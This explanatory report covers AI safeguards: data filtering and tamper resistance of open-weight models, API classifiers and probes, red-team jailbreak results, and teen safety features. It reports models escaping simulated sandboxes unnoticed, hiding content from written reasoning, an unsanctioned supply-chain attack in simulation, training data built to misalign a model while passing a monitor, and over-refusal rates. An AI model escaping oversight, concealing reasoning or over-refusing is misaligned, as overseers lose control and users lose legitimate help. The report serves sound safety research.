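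The financial barrier is modest. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands, but they expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. The harmless test questions and texts they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would require scarcer expertise. This argument is plausible for knowledge that only specialists have, but much weaker where the missing material is already in a public database.

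The main limit of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody supplies to it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract, which an app with a web search could supply automatically. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The model may add little when the information is easy to find, because a person could read the same search results without it, but it could add much more when the information is spread over many technical papers.

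O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false biology, expecting false information to be harder to correct than missing information. This didn't work at scale, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false texts made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

### What the 2026 experiments added

Several later studies found that filtering removes more ability from larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed unwanted tokens from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Roland and colleagues, as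 cited by Maiwald and colleagues, found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

Maiwald and colleagues tested whether this also holds for protein models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of from text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to predict the effects of mutations. Predictions improved with model size, but on viral proteins the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones, compared with 99 per cent as much on other proteins. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the loss. Filtering had almost no effect on this test for some other viral families, including the one that contains influenza, so a filter that looks effective on average can still fail for particular dangerous viruses.

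These results concern how much ability filtering removes. For open-weight models it matters just as much how hard the ability is to restore.

| Study | Largest model tested | What the model lacked | Fine-tuning needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to weapons | Up to 305 million tokens, about $50 |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 92 million tokens, against 13 million after unlearning |
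| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 2.1 million tokens, against 0.1 million after filtering alone |

The token counts in different rows are hard to compare. Each study stops when the model has caught up with an unfiltered one of the same size, and a small model with little training has less to catch up on. The comparisons within each study are more reliable, and in all of them measures taken during pretraining last longer than unlearning.

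Glarou and Jaggi's method looks the most promising relative to filtering. It tripled the fine-tuning needed at 113 million parameters and multiplied it by 20 at about 1 billion, with almost no loss of general ability. The barrier is still tiny in absolute terms. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning the larger model on 2.1 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^16 operations, or roughly half a minute on one H100 chip. If the factor kept growing with size, the method could matter a great deal for large models, but nobody can safely project that from four models of at most 1 billion parameters.

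The studies' findings also differ on how durability changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for protein models. One likely reason is that Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. The protein result also makes it less likely that a lack of data will stop attackers, because the viral sequences came from UniRef50, a public database.

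Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenge the idea that missing information is what slows an attacker down. Two copies of a model can give identical answers and contain identical information, yet learn at different speeds when somebody fine-tunes them. A guarantee based only on what a model lacks has to cover both copies, so it can promise no more than the faster one delivers:

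guaranteed recovery time ≤ recovery time of the fastest equivalent copy

They also build a simple mathematical model that contains no information about the unwanted task and still learns it in a single step.

Rosati and colleagues then tested the *Deep Ignorance* models. They made a change to the filtered model that needed little compute and left its answers the same. This raised its accuracy on the training questions after 293 steps of fine-tuning from 58.5 to 69.3 per cent, compared with 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered model. A comparable change to the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, reversing the apparent benefit of filtering. They conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance.

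Their own figures support a weaker conclusion, that part of the measured resistance came from something other than missing knowledge and that an attacker can remove that part with little effort. On questions outside the training set, the altered filtered model reached 54 per cent, against 60 per cent for the unfiltered one, so some of the gap remained. The test was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study. A developer that wants to claim tamper resistance now has to test against this kind of attack.

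Filtering a subject out of the training data can also make it harder to train a model to refuse questions about that subject, because the model might need to know the subject to recognise them. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer that wants both protections therefore has another reason to filter out individual tokens rather than whole documents.

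The largest filtered language model in these studies is still the 2025 one, which has 6.9 billion parameters. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers said they filtered their pretraining data, but that none said exactly what they removed or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the published findings apply to the most capable models.

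### Training data that passes screening

Filtering training data by subject can miss harmful data that looks harmless. In experiments on what is known as emergent misalignment, fine-tuning models on a narrow set of examples, such as insecure computer code, made them behave badly in unrelated situations. Some later experiments got a similar effect from data that seemed innocent, including biographical facts that were each harmless on their own.

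In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), who work on safety at Anthropic, tested whether screening would catch such data. They instructed a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model and also pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its real training data. Claude could practise against that monitor and, given enough attempts, wrote data that did both.

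The test deliberately favoured the attacker. An outsider would rarely have the company's monitor to practise on, the target was a small, undeployed model, and Anthropic has other defences besides screening. The finding still shows a serious limit of safeguards in the training pipeline, because a monitor that judges examples by how they look can approve every one and miss their combined effect on the model. Rathi and Radford mention a similar problem with knowledge, since some texts improve a capability without containing any of the relevant facts.

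Developers therefore need to test the trained model as well as inspect the data. This matters most before an open-weight release, because they can't recall the copies if they find a problem later.

### What remains after release, theft or imitation

A developer can lose control of a model's weights by publishing them or through theft. A competitor can also imitate a model without its weights by sending it many requests and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation.

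| Safeguard | After open release | After theft | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| App settings, warnings and system prompt | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| API classifiers, account checks and logs | Gone | Gone | Gone from the new model |
| Trained refusals | Copied, but easy to remove | Copied, but easy to remove | Present only if the new model's training includes them |
| Knowledge missing from the weights | Still missing until someone trains it in | Still missing until someone trains it in | Still missing unless the imitator has another source |

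A developer that plans to release a model's weights can prepare for the loss of the outer safeguards by filtering the training data, removing the refusals from a test copy to see what remains, and publishing a smaller model if the result is too dangerous. A developer whose weights are stolen has no such chance to prepare. A company that serves its best model only through an API may deliberately leave dangerous knowledge in the weights, because some verified customers need it and classifiers block it for the rest. If someone stole those weights, only the model's refusals would limit access to that knowledge. For such a model, hardware that protects the weights matters more than any safeguard the company can train into them.

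Imitation differs from copying the weights because the imitator gets only what the original model's answers contain. If the original refuses every question about a dangerous subject, its answers teach the new model little about that subject. But the imitator can leave the refusals out of the training data and end up with a model that has the original's general skill without its tendency to refuse. The new model would then have to get any dangerous knowledge from elsewhere, such as the imitator's own pretraining data.

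Researchers have used the same property to make a model safer. O'Brien and colleagues describe a study by Lee and colleagues in which a new model of up to 500 million parameters learned from another model's output on filtered data. The new model did not pick up the unwanted ability, which was harder to restore than after ordinary unlearning. Gomes lists watermarks, model fingerprints, registers of where models come from and liability under intellectual property law as measures against unauthorised imitation. Most of these help the original developer prove that somebody copied its model, which is useful in court but does not restore the lost safeguards.

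### The case for open weights

One argument for open release is that it gives countries that can't build advanced models a way to use them. Gomes cites a count of public cloud regions, the places where large providers run data centres. It found regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. China and the United States together had 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. A country without these chips can still download a finished model, adapt it to its own languages and laws, and run it without sending citizens' data abroad. Open weights also let independent researchers examine a model directly. Much of the evidence on how safeguards fail, including the Safety Gap Toolkit and the test of *Deep Ignorance* by Rosati and colleagues, exists because researchers could download the models.

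Gomes also argues that restricting open weights would not remove the danger. The experiment that compromised a model by fine-tuning it on ten examples used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own API. Capable open models are already circulating, and no single country can withdraw them. Gomes says restrictions push people towards unmonitored models, citing among other evidence a 2025 survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools.

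That survey mainly shows that employees ignore bans on convenient products. It provides little evidence on whether somebody planning a biological attack would find an equally good model elsewhere. The comparison with closed models also leaves out an important difference in what developers can do after release. After the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI could start inspecting customers' fine-tuning data or switch the service off, but a developer that has released weights has neither option.

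The strongest objection to open release is that it is permanent, while knowledge of the risks keeps changing. A year after a developer publishes a model that seems safe, somebody may find an easier way to restore what the filter removed or a better tool to combine with the model. Delay has some value even if a rival eventually publishes something similar, because governments and companies can use the time to fix software or prepare for new threats. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put the lag between closed and open models at six to twelve months.

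Gomes accepts that the benefits and risks of open weights are inseparable, because anyone free to adapt a model is also free to remove its refusals. But the size of the risk depends on the model. The case for release is strong for a model that could give an attacker little useful information even without its refusals. It is weakest for a large model whose refusals block access to dangerous knowledge, because the measured gap is widest there and the refusals cost almost nothing to remove.

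Filtering could make more models suitable for release, provided that developers test them with the refusals removed and with relevant documents supplied. It could also let a developer give some users more sensitive information than others without training two models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive research only for trusted users. The model could then give a trusted biologist a full answer that it could not give a stranger, but only while the developer controls the database.

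## What can a company enforce when it serves a model through an API?

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can inspect every request and every answer, block either one, and close the account of a customer who breaks its rules. These controls apply to every app built on the model, because each app has to send its requests through the API. But the company usually can't see who is using another company's app, or what that person does with the answer.

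The owner can also repair its safeguards after release, for example by updating its classifiers for all customers at once when somebody finds a jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests in which experts tried to develop universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a given field. They needed about 20 minutes for an open-weight model and about five hours for a well-defended closed one.

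### Checking the account

Each API request normally carries a key, a secret code that identifies the account. Before issuing a key, the company can ask for a payment card, a company registration or proof of identity. It can also limit how many requests a new account may send.

These checks prevent little misuse by themselves, since people steal API keys and an honest company's users may misuse the model. They help mainly by making bans harder to evade, because someone who loses an account needs another identity and another way to pay before trying again.

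### Screening requests, answers and internal signals

An input classifier checks a request before the model answers it. It is often a smaller language model, fine-tuned to estimate the probability that the text breaks a rule. The company sets the probability threshold at which the classifier blocks a request. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones, an error called a false refusal.

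*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers. Staff first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of household chemicals and forbids instructions for purifying restricted ones, so the fifteen-year-old's question about cleaning products should pass. A language model without safety training then writes example requests and answers for each subject. Software rephrases and translates these examples and adds known jailbreak styles, and Anthropic trains the classifier on the results. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples.

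An output classifier reads the answer. Many apps show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the classifier can't wait for the end. After each token, Anthropic's version estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful:

stop if P(complete answer is harmful | tokens so far) > threshold

The software around the classifier has to act on this estimate immediately. In one test, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had raised an alarm, and Sharma and colleagues at first mistook the result for a universal jailbreak.

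A probe reads the model's internal signals instead of its text. As a model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

harm score = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

The *a* values are the activations, and training on harmful and harmless conversations sets *w* and *b*. The function σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many. One odd word can produce a high score, so they average the score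 over neighbouring tokens.

Only a company that runs the weights can use a probe, because a probe reads the model's activations. The homework company can run its own classifiers on the text it sends to the API and the text it gets back, but it never receives the activations.

### Monitoring across conversations and accounts

Some misuse becomes visible only over time. One account may trigger dozens of blocked requests in a week, or many new accounts may send nearly identical text. A very large volume of varied questions may come from a competitor collecting answers to train an imitation of the model. The company can respond by slowing the account down, having staff review it, or closing it.

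Monitoring is useful because attackers usually fail many times before they succeed. In the final test by Cunningham and colleagues, invited attackers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. Attackers who weren't invited would have to send thousands of suspicious requests without losing their account, or keep opening new ones. An API with good monitoring is therefore probably harder to attack than such tests suggest. Monitoring helps much less once someone shares a working jailbreak, because other people can then succeed on their first attempt.

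This work is harder when an app has many users. If the homework company sends all its pupils' questions through one account, a few bad requests are hard to spot among thousands of ordinary ones, and closing the account would cut off every pupil. The homework company can solve both problems by labelling each pupil's requests with a code, which need not reveal the pupil's name.

### Screening fine-tuning jobs

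When a company offers fine-tuning through its API, as OpenAI did in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, the customer uploads examples and the company uses them to train the altered model on its own servers.

Before training, the owner can screen the examples with a classifier, which should catch openly harmful ones. It may miss data that only looks harmless, like the examples Claude wrote in Anthropic's experiment. The owner should therefore also send the finished model a standard set of harmful requests and compare its refusals with the original model's before the customer can use it.

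A fine-tuned model stays on the owner's servers, so output classifiers can still check its answers. Probes may need retraining because fine-tuning changes the activations they read. AISI warns that access to fine-tuning can add weaknesses that are hard to mitigate.

### Different access for verified users

The text of a request often doesn't show whether the sender means harm. A bank's security team and a thief may both ask how to exploit a flaw in the same server software. Even experts can disagree about which requests are dangerous. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wanted test requests with no plausible innocent purpose, and had two specialists rate each of the more technical ones. The specialists mostly agreed, but less so on chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures can have industrial or educational uses.

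With verified access, what a customer may get from a model depends on who the customer is as well as on the text. An organisation shows who it is and why it needs the information, and the model's owner then relaxes certain classifiers for its account or lets it use a restricted model, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Relaxing a classifier requires no change to the weights. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026), for example, reports tests of OpenAI's model with its cybersecurity classifiers turned off.

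This approach matters most in cybersecurity, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. AISI notes that subjects with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to safeguard without hurting honest users. Verification also makes some keys more valuable to steal, so the model's owner has good reason to monitor verified accounts closely.

### What thousands of hours of attacks found

Anthropic's researchers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to build a weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't tell which were wrong. A jailbreak that works for only one question is much less useful to a novice.

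In the 2025 study, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. It offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, but nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

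The prototype refused too many legitimate requests for everyday use, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version to block information on chemical weapons. They tested it automatically with jailbreaks that were not in its training data. The model alone blocked 14 per cent of them, and with the classifiers it blocked more than 95 per cent. Refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7 per cent. However, the 3,000 hours of human attacks tested only the stricter prototype, so they are not evidence that the later version resists human attackers.

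Cunningham and colleagues had people attack systems closer to those in everyday use. They first used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, but some attacks succeeded because the request and the answer each looked harmless when checked separately. Their next version checked the two together, and later versions did the same with less computation. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

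| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost compared with the older system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

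Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, which combines a probe with a classifier. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find and did not work for all eight questions.

The evidence that the final system costs less is stronger than the evidence that it is more secure. If it were as weak as the oldest system, testers would still find one vulnerability or none in 198,000 attempts about one time in nine by chance, although the average would be about 3.7. Skilled attackers outside the rewards programme also found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

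The percentages in the last column compare each system's cost with that of older classifiers, not with the cost of running the model. If the older system added about 24 per cent to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the final one would add less than 1 per cent.

Disguises used to get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent correctly without a disguise, but only 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. Because the loss depends on the disguise, an attacker can keep looking for one that reduces accuracy less.

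### Independent tests

AISI, which tests models from several companies, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has examined, though the effort required has risen sharply for some of them. AISI compared two models released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the earlier model in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, which worked on 98 per cent of requests. Developing a new method for the later model took an expert more than seven hours, and that method worked on 89 per cent.

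Protection varies greatly between companies and subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that jailbreaking took about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and about five hours for others. For a single model, AISI's experts needed five hours to develop a universal jailbreak for biological requests and 10 minutes for other kinds. Newer figures suggest that some companies have strengthened their safeguards outside biology too. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The tests may have differed, so the comparison is rough.

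The time experts need is a useful measure, but AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. It also notes that a jailbroken model's answers may be wrong. Automation could reduce the time needed. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Timm and colleagues, who work with FAR.AI, measured cost in dollars instead of hours. In June and July 2026 they tested models from four companies through their APIs, using 360 harmful requests about hacking and about chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological, and explosive weapons. They created 1,000 attacks by randomly combining 67 known techniques, and an experienced tester designed 500 more. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one field.

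| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

Automated graders scored the answers. When checked against human judgements on 600 examples, they counted 2.3 per cent of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of successful ones. The jailbreak counts in the table are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

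The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible with AISI's record of breaking everything it tests. Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, which don't change in response to the model's answers, while AISI's experts could develop new ones for a particular system. The leaderboard therefore tests whether a company has dealt with well-known attacks. Timm and colleagues propose resistance to such attacks as a minimum standard, and argue that companies can meet it with publicly described defences that other developers already use.

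A more capable model does not necessarily have better safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that general ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in models' resistance to attack. It attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defences.

### False alarms in 100 million requests

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose an API receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest:

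true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 99,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 500,000

About one alarm in 5,300 is real. Spending five minutes on each alarm would take more than 5,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. If the classifier automatically blocked every request it flagged, half a million legitimate requests would fail each day.

A first screen that uses little compute, followed by a more intensive check, reduces both total compute and false alarms. The first screen can be oversensitive because it only decides which requests get a closer look. In Anthropic's final system, the first screen was a probe, which sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second check.

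In the example, that would send 5.5 million requests to the second check, which uses more compute. Suppose these requests include 98 of the 100 harmful ones, and the second check catches 97 per cent of those 98 and wrongly flags 0.9 per cent of the harmless requests it receives. These rates are invented, but they produce roughly the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

| | One classifier for everything | Cheap screen, then a costlier check |
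|---|---|---|
| Requests that get the costlier check | 100 million | 5.5 million |
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless requests flagged | About 500,000 | About 50,000 |

The saving in computing follows from a simple formula:

average cost = cost of first screen + share passed on × cost of second check

In Anthropic's earlier two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10 per cent of traffic on to it. The system therefore used on average 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the larger second classifier on everything. If the first stage is instead a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5 per cent of traffic, the average falls to about 0.055, or about one eighth of the earlier system's.

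A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both react to the word "toxin", the second will repeat most of the first one's errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, so their final system combines the scores of the probe and the classifier. The probe runs first, and a harmful request it misses never reaches the second check, which is another reason to make the probe oversensitive.

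The remaining 50,000 false alarms would not be spread evenly among users. In one comparison, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did. Even when the average refusal rate is low, biologists and chemists can therefore be refused much more often than other users, and they have the most to gain from verified access. The company can also require stronger evidence for harsher measures, by letting the classifier block a single answer but having a person review the record before closing an account.

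### Harmful tasks in innocent pieces

Somebody planning a fraud could ask for a polite delivery notice, a payment form and a list of common surnames in three separate conversations. Many honest businesses send similar requests. A classifier that blocked all such requests would make the model useless for much normal work.

If a user splits a harmful project into several requests, reading the whole conversation helps a company detect it when the requests appear together, and monitoring the account helps when they appear on different days. Neither works if the user spreads the requests over several accounts or companies. Dividing up a difficult scientific project also takes knowledge that a novice may lack, though an open-weight model could do some of that planning. The company can therefore withhold a few critical pieces of information more easily than it can recognise every harmful project.

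### Customers who want no records

Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, have strong reasons to want the API's owner to delete their requests immediately, an arrangement called zero data retention. Classifiers and probes can still work under it, because they need the text only while the model is answering. But nobody can investigate an alarm later or search past conversations for patterns.

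A compromise would be to store the number of blocked requests without their text, but that number is hard to interpret. At a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, a customer sending a million harmless requests a day would have about 500 blocked. A sudden rise could justify asking the customer for an explanation, but the owner could not check the answer without the text. The owner could instead refuse this arrangement for its most dangerous models, or offer it only to verified customers.

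### Reasoning that leaves no text

Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, and the company that runs the API can have another model read them. These steps may reveal a plan that the final answer leaves out. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the steps as well as the requests and answers, but this works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters.

Newer models can do more without written reasoning. In tests for AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit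 for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models can also leave specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without being told to.

AISI also instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15 per cent of theirs. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of them overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

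The loss of visible reasoning weakens some API safeguards more than others. An output classifier can still find a dangerous recipe, because the person who wants it needs it to appear in the answer. Agents become harder to monitor. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one AI agent usually monitors another by reading both its actions and its written reasoning. Without the reasoning, the monitor has only the actions, which may look routine on their own. Probes may recover part of what is lost, because they don't need the model to write anything.

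## What can the user interface do that the layers beneath it cannot?

The interface can find out things about a person that never appear in a request, such as their age or how long they have been chatting. It can also act outside the conversation, for example by alerting a parent, locking the app at bedtime or asking permission before an agent deletes a file. A model can't do any of this without an app or other software around it. However, tests in 2026 found that several of these safeguards rarely worked when needed, and that people often approve an agent's actions without reading them closely.

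### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark, 1984) gives the classic reason for putting a function at the edge of a system. Its main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check for errors on every link, but a faulty disk can still damage the file before it enters the network or after it leaves. Only the programs at the two ends can compare the finished copy with the original. Checks inside the network can save time by catching some errors early, but they can't replace that comparison.

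Saltzer, Reed and Clark's argument for placing functions at the ends of a system covers only those that need knowledge the ends alone have, and many AI safeguards seem to fit. A parent clearing out a cupboard could ask the fifteen-year-old's question about cleaning products in the same words as a teenager in distress, but the app may have the user's date of birth, weeks of earlier chats and a record of how long the user has been typing.

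The comparison with file copying is imperfect because the sender and receiver of a file both want the copy to be correct, whereas a teenager may want a safeguard to fail, and an app maker may lose money if a reminder shortens use. A safeguard at the edge is therefore close to the people with the most reason to disable it.

### What an app can pass down to the model

An app can share much of what it knows with the API's owner, and not only the user's age.

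| What matters | Where it shows | Can the app pass it down? | What still needs the interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Account details, age checks, signals from the device | Yes, though the API's owner has to trust the label | Asking for proof |
| Distress | The conversation, sometimes over weeks | Yes, if the app sends earlier chats too | Alerting a parent |
| Length of use | The app's clock | Yes | Pausing or closing the app |
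| Consent | A button or a typed answer | Yes, once the person has decided | Asking the person |
| Purpose | What the person says, and what the product is for | Only as a claim that nobody has checked | Limiting the product to one task |

In March 2026, OpenAI released teen safety rules that developers can give to a classifier as instructions, but it also urged developers to add other safeguards, including user controls and careful product design.

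So the end-to-end argument applies to AI only in a narrower form. The interface has to collect the information and interact with the user, but a lower layer can often do the blocking. Passing information down also reduces privacy, because more companies then learn that a user is a child or is in distress.

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, combines the two layers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in it if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates they are under 18. The launch added homework reminders, hours when a tutoring mode is on by default, and alerts to parents about eating disorders. OpenAI also promised break reminders and cues that identify ChatGPT as AI.

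The most detailed outside test is *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 7 October by Common Sense Media, the American children's media watchdog. The report describes the product as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, rather than a separate app or model. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the comparison can't show that the teen features caused any difference in the results. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

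### Finding out a user's age

An app can ask for a user's age, estimate it from behaviour or require proof. Asking is easy and collects little data, but a child can lie. Requiring proof is a stronger check, but adults also have to identify themselves, and a child can still use an adult's account.

ChatGPT combines all three. Users state their age when they register, and a machine learning model then checks for signs that the account belongs to a minor, such as the times of day it is used and the topics discussed. Adults whom the model misclassifies as minors can prove their age through an outside company, Persona.

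Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's age estimation on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, school lockers and middle-school homework, and in some they said they were 13. None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even though some of ChatGPT's replies gave the user's age as 13.

That failure doesn't fit the simple version of the end-to-end argument, in which the lower layers lack the necessary knowledge. The conversation contained the user's age and the model used it, but the account didn't change. A parent who saw such a reply might wrongly think that the teen protections were on.

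The test shows that the system can miss obvious cases, but it covered too few accounts to show how often. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no figure for how many users it wrongly places in the teen version. The company has announced a twice-yearly safety report, but *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not commit to including the error rates of its age prediction.

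Both kinds of error matter because minors are a small share of the accounts registered to adults. Suppose a service has 100 million such accounts, 5 million of which belong to minors, and its system detects 80 per cent of the minors and misjudges 5 per cent of the adults:

minors moved = 5,000,000 × 0.80 = 4,000,000

adults moved = 95,000,000 × 0.05 = 4,750,000

More than half of the people it moves to restricted settings would be adults, who would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions. A million minors would keep adult settings. These rates are invented, but outsiders would need both rates to judge a real service.

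### Parental controls and alerts

Parental controls let someone who knows the child decide how the child uses the product. After linking accounts, a parent can set quiet hours and, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, manage voice mode, image generation and saved memories. OpenAI can also alert the parent when its systems detect a serious risk such as suicide or self-harm.

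These controls only help families that use them. The teen has to agree to the link and can end it at any time. Common Sense Media says parental controls, particularly on social media, don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

To test the alerts, the watchdog created more than a dozen linked accounts and had testers pose as teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and explicitly mentioned suicide, self-harm or disordered eating from early on. No parent account received an alert.

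OpenAI disputed this result. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have begun and ended before the parental controls were fully activated. It also told the watchdog that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and later added this to its help pages. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, but did not publish how many.

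OpenAI's objection weakens the evidence from the new accounts, but it doesn't explain the results from accounts that testers used for weeks. Before the launch, one linked account sent 541 prompts that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need a crisis resource. These produced two alerts, one three hours after the first such prompt and the other three days after it. A different account sent 251 such prompts after the launch and also produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on those subjects. A parent would probably want more than two alerts over several weeks of such conversations, though not one for every prompt. The watchdog suspects that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a single message is, but four alerts are too few to confirm that.

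The three-hour delay is a problem even if OpenAI is right about the test. A parent who links the accounts one evening because a child seems unwell might reasonably expect the alerts to work at once.

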